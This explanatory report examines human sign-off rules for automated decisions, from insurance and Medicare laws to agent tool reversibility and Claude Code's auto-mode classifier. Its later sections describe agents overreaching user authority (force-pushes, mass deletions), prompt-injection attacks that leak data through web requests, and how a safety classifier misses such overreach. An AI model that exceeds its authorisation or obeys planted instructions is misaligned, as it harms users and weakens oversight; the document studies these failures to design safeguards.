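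Texas went further. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* began with the same "sole basis" wording as Nebraska's law. A committee then rewrote the bill so that an insurer's reviewers could not use an automated system even to suggest a denial or help make one. The Legislature dropped the words about suggesting and assisting from the final text, and barred reviewers from using such a system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination."

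Texas law therefore leaves room for argument about whether software may recommend a denial that a doctor then signs. An insurer could point out that the legislature considered a ban on recommendations and dropped it. A patient could reply that a denial the software recommended is partly the software's work, and that the word "partly" must rule out something that "sole basis" would have allowed. On the patient's reading, Texas has much the same rule as Canada's immigration department, where software may either approve an application or make no recommendation.

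The 2026 laws mostly follow the looser model. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) lists six. Georgia expressly lets AI take part in decisions but requires a clinician to review and approve each denial. Utah requires the clinician's judgement to be separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it, which is hard to inspect because it concerns the clinician's state of mind. Washington requires a qualified professional for each denial and makes insurers report how many requests they denied with AI's help, so the regulator can track that number.

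These laws leave out many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law exempts such plans from most state insurance rules, and that most workers with employer insurance belong to one. Almost all the state laws also concern medical necessity, so they may not cover a denial made because the plan excludes the treatment. A federal rule requires a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own programme.

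### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. In January of that year the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers about a dozen services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. A technology company in each state reviews the requests.

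A doctor's office uploads the patient's records to the company's website, and software approves requests that meet Medicare's criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, which the agency calls a "non-affirmation". The doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician. If the doctor treats the patient without first submitting a request, a clinician reviews the bill before Medicare pays or denies it, so software can approve alone only when the doctor asks in advance.

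In Texas the clinicians seem to have changed many outcomes. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites Washington Post figures showing that about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed at first, or 22 of the 38 per hundred. If they had only been signing off on the software's results, that share would have been close to zero. But the figures cover only one state in the program's first months, and they don't measure how many of the remaining 16 refusals per hundred requests were right. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, though for a different mix of services.

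The head of Humata Health, whose system is used in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) that the system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. By that figure, about one in eight patients who qualify still has to wait for a person. The 88% is not the approval rate for all requests.

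CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from refusals and nothing directly for approvals, so the clinician who has to sign a refusal works for a company that profits from it. But a company loses the payment if the doctor later succeeds with a resubmission or an appeal, and it gets only one payment per patient for each service, however many times it refuses. CMS also audits decisions and can end a company's contract.

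CMS adjusts the payments for accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that poor quality scores cut payments by only 5–10% (EFF, 2026). A company that took the full 10% cut would recover it by increasing its paid refusals by about 11%. Audits and appeals make that less attractive, but how much less depends on how often patients and doctors contest a refusal.

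The same records show long delays. CMS publicly promises an answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to the New Jersey company in February about 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. An April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

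Requiring a human signature on refusals can't explain all of this. Most of these patients previously needed no permission, so even a perfect system would have added a step. The companies also blamed a rushed start. In Ohio the contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and announced that it would approve every request until it was. That is the natural fallback when only refusals need a clinician. Ohio's doctors still complained in March of waits of more than a month, because Innovaccer had missed its deadline for opening the website and an approval doesn't help a patient if it never reaches the doctor.

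In July the Senate voted along party lines against repealing the pilot, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### European rules that turn on adverse effect

European law has both one-sided and two-sided rules about automated decisions. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and prosecutors use personal data, is partly one-sided. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. The prohibition would probably cover police software that put someone on a watch list, but not software that closed a file with no consequence for the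 suspect. When a law does authorise such a decision, a human may step in only after the person asks, which is weaker protection than requiring human sign-off in advance.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which protects people who find work through apps such as those for taxi rides and food delivery, makes the distinction more clearly. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally detrimental decision. The paragraph doesn't require a human to decide to open an account or lift a suspension. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the article directly against a private company, because a directive binds only the state until national law puts it into effect.

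By contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether it is good or bad for the person. Such a decision is allowed only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If a European accident insurer copied ACC's system, its automatic acceptances would need one of those justifications, even though the claimants would be unlikely to object.

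The difficulty that divides Nebraska from Texas also arises under the GDPR, because a company could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by adding a person who merely agrees. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 may therefore apply even if a bank employee later signs the rejection.

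The clear advantage of a rule that covers every significant decision is that nobody has to settle in advance for whom a decision is adverse. But the rule treats harmless approvals the same as denials, and an organisation that must justify both has less reason to concentrate its staff on the denials.

### The case for putting the person on refusals

The main argument for requiring a person only for refusals is that a wrongly refused person bears the error alone, while everyone who pays into the scheme shares the cost of a wrong approval. The argument is stronger when most claims are valid. If 96% are valid and both judges are as accurate as those in the invented fund, the break-even ratio rises from 2.67 to about 7. For a sprained ankle, a wrong approval is very unlikely to be seven times as bad as a wrong refusal.

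A refusal also creates duties that an approval doesn't, because the refused person usually has a right to reasons and to an appeal. The Platform Work Directive, for instance, requires a written statement of reasons by the day a suspension takes effect. A person who actually considered the case can explain it better than one who must reconstruct what a score meant, but a signer who only glanced at the file doesn't have this advantage.

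The right of appeal also supports the opposite arrangement, because people who are refused have a reason to report a mistake. Wrong refusals therefore tend to come to light, at least among claimants with the time and confidence to complain. People who receive money by mistake rarely report it, so an organisation that lets software approve alone has to look for wrong approvals itself, as ACC does with its weekly sample of 650 claims. Without such a sample, ACC could not have known that its 90% threshold was safe.

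The rarity of refusals, which defenders of these gates often cite, keeps the review workload small only if the software can identify which cases deserve refusal. A system that may only approve or refer sends staff every uncertain case. ACC declines about 4% of claims, but at the original threshold its system referred 30% of non-specialist claims. Even with the system accepting 90%, staff probably accept most of the claims referred to them. The workload depends on how willing the organisation is to let doubtful cases through, and ACC could let more through because its simple claims cost little and it can revisit them later.

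On the evidence from all three countries, the most serious objection to approve-only systems is the wait for human review. People whose cases need a reviewer tend to have unusual injuries, complicated lives or incomplete papers, and they wait while others get an answer in minutes. An approve-only system should in principle help them too, because it leaves reviewers fewer easy files, but only if the organisation keeps those reviewers. The queue can also overflow if the threshold for approval is too strict, as it did in ACC's first month. ACC responded by approving more, which an agency that fears fraud could not do.

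Medicare has reason to fear wrong approvals. Federal inspectors warned in 2025 that its spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, had risen nearly 700% in two years. If software approved alone, a dishonest clinic would be paid quickly as long as its paperwork looked right. A wrong approval can also hurt the patient. Kyphoplasty, a spinal operation on the WISeR list, carries the risks of surgery, and a patient who didn't need it is worse off for having had it.

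Approvals can also put strangers at risk, which is presumably why Canada lets software decide whether a visitor meets the conditions of a visa but has an officer assess crime and security. The platform rule handles this kind of risk less well. If a passenger reports that a driver assaulted her, Article 10(5) requires a human decision before the company restricts his account, and he can go on accepting passengers until then. A company can meet the rule by keeping staff on duty at night, but the delay still protects the driver while putting his next passenger at risk. A rule written only around harm to the account holder doesn't address that risk.

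### When the reassuring answer is the dangerous one

In medical imaging, a mistaken all-clear can do the most harm, even though it is the answer patients hope for. A patient whom software wrongly flags as ill usually gets a second look, but one it wrongly clears goes home, has no reason to appeal and may learn of the mistake only when the disease has advanced.

In most hospitals a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, signs every report, whether the scan is normal or not. In 2022 ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A radiologist still signs the reports on all the X-rays that the software doesn't clear. As with ACC's system, the software can issue only the favourable result on its own, which here is "healthy" rather than "accepted".

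In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software sent 1,090 (99.1%) of those to a radiologist, which is excellent by the usual measure. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, because its makers had set it to refer anything doubtful. Of the 130 X-rays it cleared in all, 10 were abnormal, or about one in thirteen, and one of those was critically abnormal. By comparison, ACC's checks found one wrong approval in more than 5,000.

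Most of the difference comes from the mix of cases. Nearly all of ACC's claims are valid, while nearly three-quarters of these X-rays showed something wrong. With judges as accurate as the invented fund's, the break-even ratio for the X-rays is about 0.12. A second reader should therefore check the clearances even if missing an illness were only an eighth as bad as a false alarm, and it is usually far worse than that.

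The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, against the software's 99%, which weakens the case for having a radiologist check the X-rays that the software clears. Part of that gap may reflect minor or already known findings that a radiologist saw no need to mention. Even so, a tired radiologist who reread the cleared X-rays might catch few of the ten abnormal ones and would have less time for the 1,399 that the software referred.

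Patients have more to gain from leaving out the doctor in eye screening. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. Patients who test positive are sent to an eye specialist, who examines them again, and those who test negative repeat the test in a year. In the trial behind the decision, the software detected 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease, so it missed about one in eight of them. A diabetic patient who already sees a specialist every year would be worse off relying on the software instead. But a family doctor's clinic can test patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination, so they lose no doctor's review when the software clears them alone.

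## Telling reversible from irreversible actions

Much of the harm from missing an eye disease comes from nobody finding the mistake in time to correct it. Some sign-off rules therefore depend on whether anyone can undo an action, regardless of whom it helps or harms. Such a rule is easy to state, but the software has to judge before each action whether someone could undo it.

### The value of keeping an option open

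The economic case for treating irreversible steps differently goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging, without yet knowing how much each choice was worth. They could preserve the forest this year and log it next year, but not the reverse. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because the authorities can use what they learn in the meantime. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem with a planned ring road through the public forests around Paris.

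The same reasoning applies to a deletion. Suppose the insurance fund's agent wants to delete a folder of old files. There is a 90% chance that nobody needs them, in which case the fund gains $100 in storage costs, and a 10% chance that the folder holds the only copy of something important, in which case the fund loses $2,000. Deleting the folder at once is worth, on average,

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $2,000 = −$110.

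An agent that had to decide immediately should keep the folder and gain nothing. But suppose the agent can ask an employee who knows whether anyone needs the files, at a cost of $5 in the employee's time. The agent then deletes the folder only when that is safe, which is worth

0.9 × $100 − $5 = $85.

Now suppose the fund can restore a deleted folder for $20. A mistake costs $20 instead of $2,000, so deleting at once is worth

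0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $20 = $88.

Asking is still worth $85, so the gate no longer pays.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a formula for option value, which here measures the benefit of asking a human before acting. Option value is the average result of choosing after the truth is known, minus the average result of the best choice made without knowing it. It is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. For the folder, choosing with full knowledge yields $90. Without an undo, the best uninformed choice is to keep the folder, which yields nothing, so the option value is $90. With an undo, the best uninformed choice is to delete the folder at once, and the option value falls to $2, less than the $5 it costs to ask.

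If the fund tries to restore the folder and fails, it still loses the $2,000. Deleting without asking is therefore better than asking first only if restoration works in at least about 98.5% of the cases where the fund needs it. Someone also has to notice the mistake while the copy still exists.

Irreversibility alone doesn't justify requiring sign-off. With these odds, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $50, whether because nobody can undo it or because undoing it is expensive. Permanently deleting a file worth $10 doesn't need sign-off. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, makes the same point using the example of losing a wisdom tooth. He adds that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, since the time it took is gone. Most real cases, he says, differ in how much reversal would cost.

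Waiting is also useful only if someone learns something in the meantime, as OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. A reviewer who knows no more about the folder than the agent does can't supply the $85. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. Sometimes the information comes only from acting. The surest way to learn whether anyone still uses an old server may be to switch it off, and an agent can do that for a week before it deletes anything.

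### Five classes of action

Early research on this problem had agents learn for themselves what they could not undo. Waghmare and Sufi give two examples from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. One, from 2017, is a learned reset policy, which keeps an agent out of situations it can't reliably leave. The other, relative reachability, penalises an agent for disrupting its access to situations it could otherwise reach. Both concern the situations the agent itself can return to. But an agent that works with a company's files and email also affects other people, who may read a message or act on it before the agent retracts it.

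Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to restore the original state unaided, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If an agent removes a colleague's access to a folder, a log may show what access the colleague had, but the agent may lack the authority to grant it again. If an agent publishes a confidential page, it can take the page down, but the people who read it still know what it said.

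Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. They classified 536 tools with AI help and call the resulting labels a draft.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up a value in a database | Act alone | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Restoring the recorded state | Saving a new version of a program in Git, which keeps a history of files | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
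| R2, compensable | A known step, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable difference | Adding a table to a database | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone | 21.5% |

The classifier assigns each tool the class of its most serious effect and assigns unknown tools to R4. Further rules can lower the class for particular uses, but only if they identify a specific safe form. Beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, doesn't make a database command safe, because the command can also run a function that changes something. An organisation can also lower a class, except that of a disclosure, by arranging a backup. The lower class then applies only if the backup is confirmed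 before the action.

By default, the software requests approval for the 172 of 536 tools rated R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the organisation's existing rules. A simpler rule requiring approval for every tool that changes anything would cover 203. The classification therefore exempts only 31 more tools than the simpler rule, because most tools that change something make changes that are hard to reverse. It might still save an organisation many approvals if its agents use those 31 tools constantly.

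Even those 31 are in doubt. Sufi used AI assistance to review a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for six. He agreed with the labels on 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. He kept just one of the 31 R1 tools in R1 and moved the other 30 into classes that require approval.

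This was a weak test of the labels because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The differences came partly from questions the definitions leave open, such as whether to count an automatic notification that tells outsiders about a change. The draft labels ignore such notifications if the change is recoverable. A stricter reader who counts them would place almost no tools between those that only look something up and those that need permission.

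### Labels from the makers of tools

Few organisations will classify hundreds of tools themselves, so it would help if the tools came with labels. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared technical standard. The server, which is the program that offers the tools, can attach four yes-or-no labels to each one: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

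None of the four labels directly covers reversibility. The label "destructive" distinguishes changes that destroy something from changes that only add something. Sending an email only adds a message, so the maker of an email tool could truthfully label it non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the email. The label for repeatable calls doesn't help either. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, so a deletion tool would qualify even if the file can't be recovered.

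Waghmare and Sufi translated the MCP labels into their own classes as closely as they could. For example, an action that changes something and reaches the outside world became R4, which covers the email. Of the 481 tools with comparable labels, the translated class was stricter than the draft class for 85 and more lenient for 33. No combination of MCP labels translates to R2, so the two classes differed for all 13 comparable tools with a draft class of R2.

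Many of these differences would not affect what a person has to approve, but 61 tools would need approval under one set of labels and not the other. Of these, 41 would need it only under the MCP labels and 20 only under the draft labels. Ten of those 20 are labeled read-only by their makers but classed as irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi. Sufi himself often departed from the draft labels, so some of the makers may be right.

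Many MCP tools have no safety labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers and found that 58.8% had none. Of the servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. By default, MCP assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive and reaches the outside world. This is cautious, but an agent program that followed it strictly would ask for approval before using more than half of these tools, including any that only look things up. According to the MCP blog, programs vary in how strictly they follow the default.

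Developers may also set a label without thinking about it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the labels on 98,291 tools. Of these, 52.8% were labelled read-only but also had the label for destructive changes filled in, which is meaningless for a tool that changes nothing. Without the largest publisher, the figure was 26%.

A dishonest server can also label a tool read-only when it deletes files. MCP's guidance to developers is therefore to treat labels as unreliable unless they trust the server, and to use technical barriers for anything they need to guarantee. Accurate labels matter more as agents make more changes to outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

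*L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, rates how reversible a tool's effects are by the least reversible kind of access the tool has, rather than relying on the maker's word. The maker may declare the tool less reversible than this rating, but if the maker declares it more reversible, the software won't start. This stops makers from overstating how reversible their tools are, though someone still has to decide how reversible each kind of access is.

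### When reading is not harmless

All of these schemes treat reading as an agent's safest action. Waghmare and Sufi tested that assumption on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the runs came from tests in which an attacker hides instructions, such as to send the attacker private data, in text that the agent will read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace it to a particular action in 29 of them. They then checked which rules would have paused that action for approval.

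A rule that pauses only high-severity actions would have caught 9 of the 29, and a rule that pauses any action that changes something would have caught 18. Waghmare and Sufi's own rule caught all 29. Once an agent has read data in a session, their rule treats any later step that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The whole advantage over the simple rule depends on whether a visit to a web page counts as reading. A visit looks like reading, but the agent has to send a request to the site, and the address it requests can contain stolen data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, their rule caught 18 of the 29 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. The 11 extra attacks all came from tests in a simulated workplace chat program.

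Across 1,209 test runs without an attack, the stricter treatment would have paused the agent 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. The nine extra pauses are worthwhile if reviewers recognise the attacks, but replaying old recordings can't test whether they do. Sorting actions by reversibility improved safety by identifying a leak that the simple rule had missed, but it did not reduce the number of interruptions.

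Reading can also close off an agent's own options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test world in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes the needed change impossible. Four of the five models tested read the wrong record in a quarter to three-quarters of their attempts. Attaching a reminder to every record prevented most of these mistakes, except with the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, which nothing helped.

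A general rule that reading is always reversible would be wrong in some cases. For example, if a claims agent opens a confidential settlement offer on behalf of the official who will decide the case, the official may have to withdraw.

### Where undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common undo procedures work. They used small artificial files and databases chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so the results show how undoing can fail, but not how often.

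The most serious failures involved work that someone else did after the agent acted. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A more careful procedure compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this procedure stopped without changing the file, so a person would have to resolve the conflict.

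Something similar happened in Git, where the agent saved a version of a program and a colleague saved another on top. The usual command for undoing the latest version then removed the colleague's version and kept the agent's. In a database, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the user's row. A test that only compared the database's original and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

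Other failures left traces of the agent's action or lost something small. Deleting a table with automatic row numbering left behind an empty internal table. Undoing a Git step partway through merging two versions of a program restored the files but lost the record that the merge was under way. A database's built-in command for cancelling a change did nothing because the tool had already made the change final.

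The same action can be reversible in one program and irreversible in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored plain text but Safari did not. All three lost text typed in an editor with formatting. Software can therefore only guess whether closing a tab is reversible unless it knows the browser and the page.

These tests suggest that actions become harder to reverse over time. Just after the agent edits a file, restoring the old copy is easy and harms nobody. A week later, several colleagues may have built on the edit. In the folder example, requiring sign-off was no longer worthwhile when an undo cost $20, but it would be worthwhile again if the cost had risen above $50 by the time anyone noticed the mistake. A fund that relies on undo instead of sign-off therefore needs to check its agents' actions promptly,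 which is presumably why the suggested rule for R1 is to act and then notify someone.

### Can anyone take back an email?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar set of classes for a different purpose, which is to let users change their minds while an agent is working without having to start again. Its four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible) roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. It has no equivalent of R3, so it doesn't distinguish an undo that the agent can perform from one that needs a person.

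The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate a message to outsiders R4, even if someone can delete the stored copy. Each classification fits some emails: a correction fixes an invitation with the wrong time, but it can't undo the disclosure when a claimant's medical records go to the wrong address.

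The stricter rule is easier to enforce, because the software doesn't have to judge what the message contains. But a reviewer would have to check every acknowledgement letter, and a busy fund could hardly keep up. The fund could instead authorise standard letters to known claimants in advance and keep individual sign-off for the rest.

When a user changes a request halfway through, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The researchers labelled each tool with its class beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test whether software can recognise an irreversible step.

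Their main theoretical claim is that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a step that nobody can undo or make up for will remain whatever the user asks for next, but it is useful in practice. Even a better model can't recall a payment, but an agent can be designed to postpone it. An agent that books a trip can compare flights, draft the itinerary and fill in the forms before it pays, so that one request for approval near the end covers the steps that matter.

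### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The argument from option value assumes that waiting keeps every option open. That is true of Arrow and Fisher's forest and of the folder, which will both still be there next year. But if the fund must file a claim by midnight and the reviewer doesn't read the request until morning, the fund will miss the deadline.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy that favour opposite choices. Money spent on cutting pollution can't be recovered, which favours waiting to learn more, but some of the damage from pollution is permanent, which favours acting now.

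Small changes in assumptions can determine whether acting now or waiting is better. In Pindyck's numerical example, society can spend $2 billion on a policy now or decide in ten years, when it will know how harmful the pollution is. Waiting is better by $87 million if the pollutant disappears at 2% a year, but acting now is better by $162 million if it disappears at 1%, because the damage lasts longer.

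An agent can face the same choice within minutes. Suppose it detects signs that an intruder is copying claimants' records, and it could disconnect the server. There is a 90% chance that the theft is real, in which case disconnecting prevents a loss of $2,000, and a 10% chance of a false alarm, in which case it costs $100 in lost business. Compared with doing nothing, disconnecting at once is worth

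0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $1,790.

If a person who knew the truth could answer instantly, asking would be worth 0.9 × $2,000 − $5, or $1,795, which is slightly better. But if the thief finishes before the answer arrives, asking saves nothing. So asking is better only if the chance of a late answer is below about one in 360.

A gate on irreversible actions can make this harder. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to a system's availability in R3, so by default their software would hold the disconnection for a person's approval, even if the agent could reconnect the server itself a minute later. It would handle the claim due at midnight worse. Filing the claim sends information to an outsider, which makes it R4, but letting the deadline pass involves no tool and so has no class. The software would therefore guard against the irreversible filing but do nothing to stop the agent from missing the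 deadline, which would also be irreversible.

To compare acting with refraining properly, a rule would have to consider what happens if the agent does nothing, and how soon. When there is a deadline, the agent can ask for sign-off early enough to meet it. There isn't time for that in an emergency, but the fund can decide in advance which protective steps an agent may take alone, such as disconnecting a server for up to an hour while it tries to reach someone.

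## How coding agents decide what to run, ask about or block

Coding agents constantly need rules like this because many of the commands they run change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model decides in the user's place whether an action can go ahead. Users can still switch back to approving each step.

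### One command through auto mode

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a program. Some branches exist only on the programmer's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those with names that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case like this from the company's incident log.

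The software first checks the user's permission rules, which might, for example, always allow a program that tidies code. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip every later check. In this case, no rule covers the deletion.

The software then allows tools that can only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review afterwards in Git. The deletion is a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer what to do. Auto mode sends most shell commands to a classifier, a language model that only decides whether to allow or block an action. It also sends the classifier web requests, uses of outside tools, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

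The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, it reviews the same material in the second stage, reasoning step by step before making the final decision. Most commands pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. An explanation might claim that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion, which could lead the classifier to allow it. Tool results can contain instructions an attacker planted in a web page. When Anthropic tried including both explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions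 but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't check whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August the company had given the classifier a few more facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code would go to a public destination.

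Auto mode should block the deletion of the branches. The request was vague, the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the loss could be permanent.

### What the classifier blocks

Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, in four groups.

| Group | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking | Overwriting shared history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Losses that nobody can reverse |
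| Weakening security | Turning off logs, editing the agent's own permissions | Loosened safeguards |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code copied from outside, searching for passwords, sending data to a service the user never named | Reliance on people or programs the user hasn't chosen to trust |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Changing the main version of a program directly, altering jobs the agent didn't start | Harm to colleagues and customers |

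Requiring human sign-off only for irreversible steps would cover the first group but miss much of the rest. Someone can turn logging back on in seconds, but the entries missed in between are lost for good. A team can usually undo a change to the main version of its program, but by then colleagues may have built on it or customers may have used it.

The same command can also be routine or harmful depending on where it sends something. For example, a command that sends code to the team's private repository is routine, but it would leak the code if the repository were public. By default, the classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, and users can add others. It also has a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

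For the claims fund, combining several directions in one rule sent every case to the reviewer. A coding agent can use such a rule because much of its work is reading files and editing its own project, and because a program rather than a person checks the rest.

A specific request from the user can override most of the rules. The exception is sending code or secrets outside, which Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

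### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Needless blocks of real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
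| Missed artificial leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like the fund's gate on refusals, so it removes wrong refusals and adds wrong approvals.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how rare overreach is. If 10 of every 10,000 calls overreach, the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more overreaching action. The stage is then worth having if one such action does less harm than roughly 780 needless blocks. If overreach were ten times as common, the threshold would be about 77 needless blocks.

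The 17% represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged later. It omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

Auto mode misses 17% of overreach, a large improvement for a user who had turned off all permission checks and was catching none of it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

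### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes the user wants colleagues to accept), and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of those changes. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the user's request as permission for it. It can make the same mistake when the user approved something similar an hour earlier.

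This probably explains why more reasoning led to more misses. The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, so it can stop the force-push without deciding what the user meant. The second stage has to decide, and the conversation often contains something that looks like approval. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier already identifies the command as destructive, so better information about reversibility would not help much. The user could settle the matter by answering one question, such as whether to overwrite the shared history, but the classifier doesn't pass the question on because it treats the user as having already agreed. As a result, users are not asked in some of the cases where their answers would be most useful.

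Wang and colleagues argue that no model can fully solve this problem, because only the user knows some of the necessary information. A user can also authorise too much by accident. Someone who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has, on a literal reading, consented to whatever an attacker wrote in it. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should remain the final authority on what they intended.

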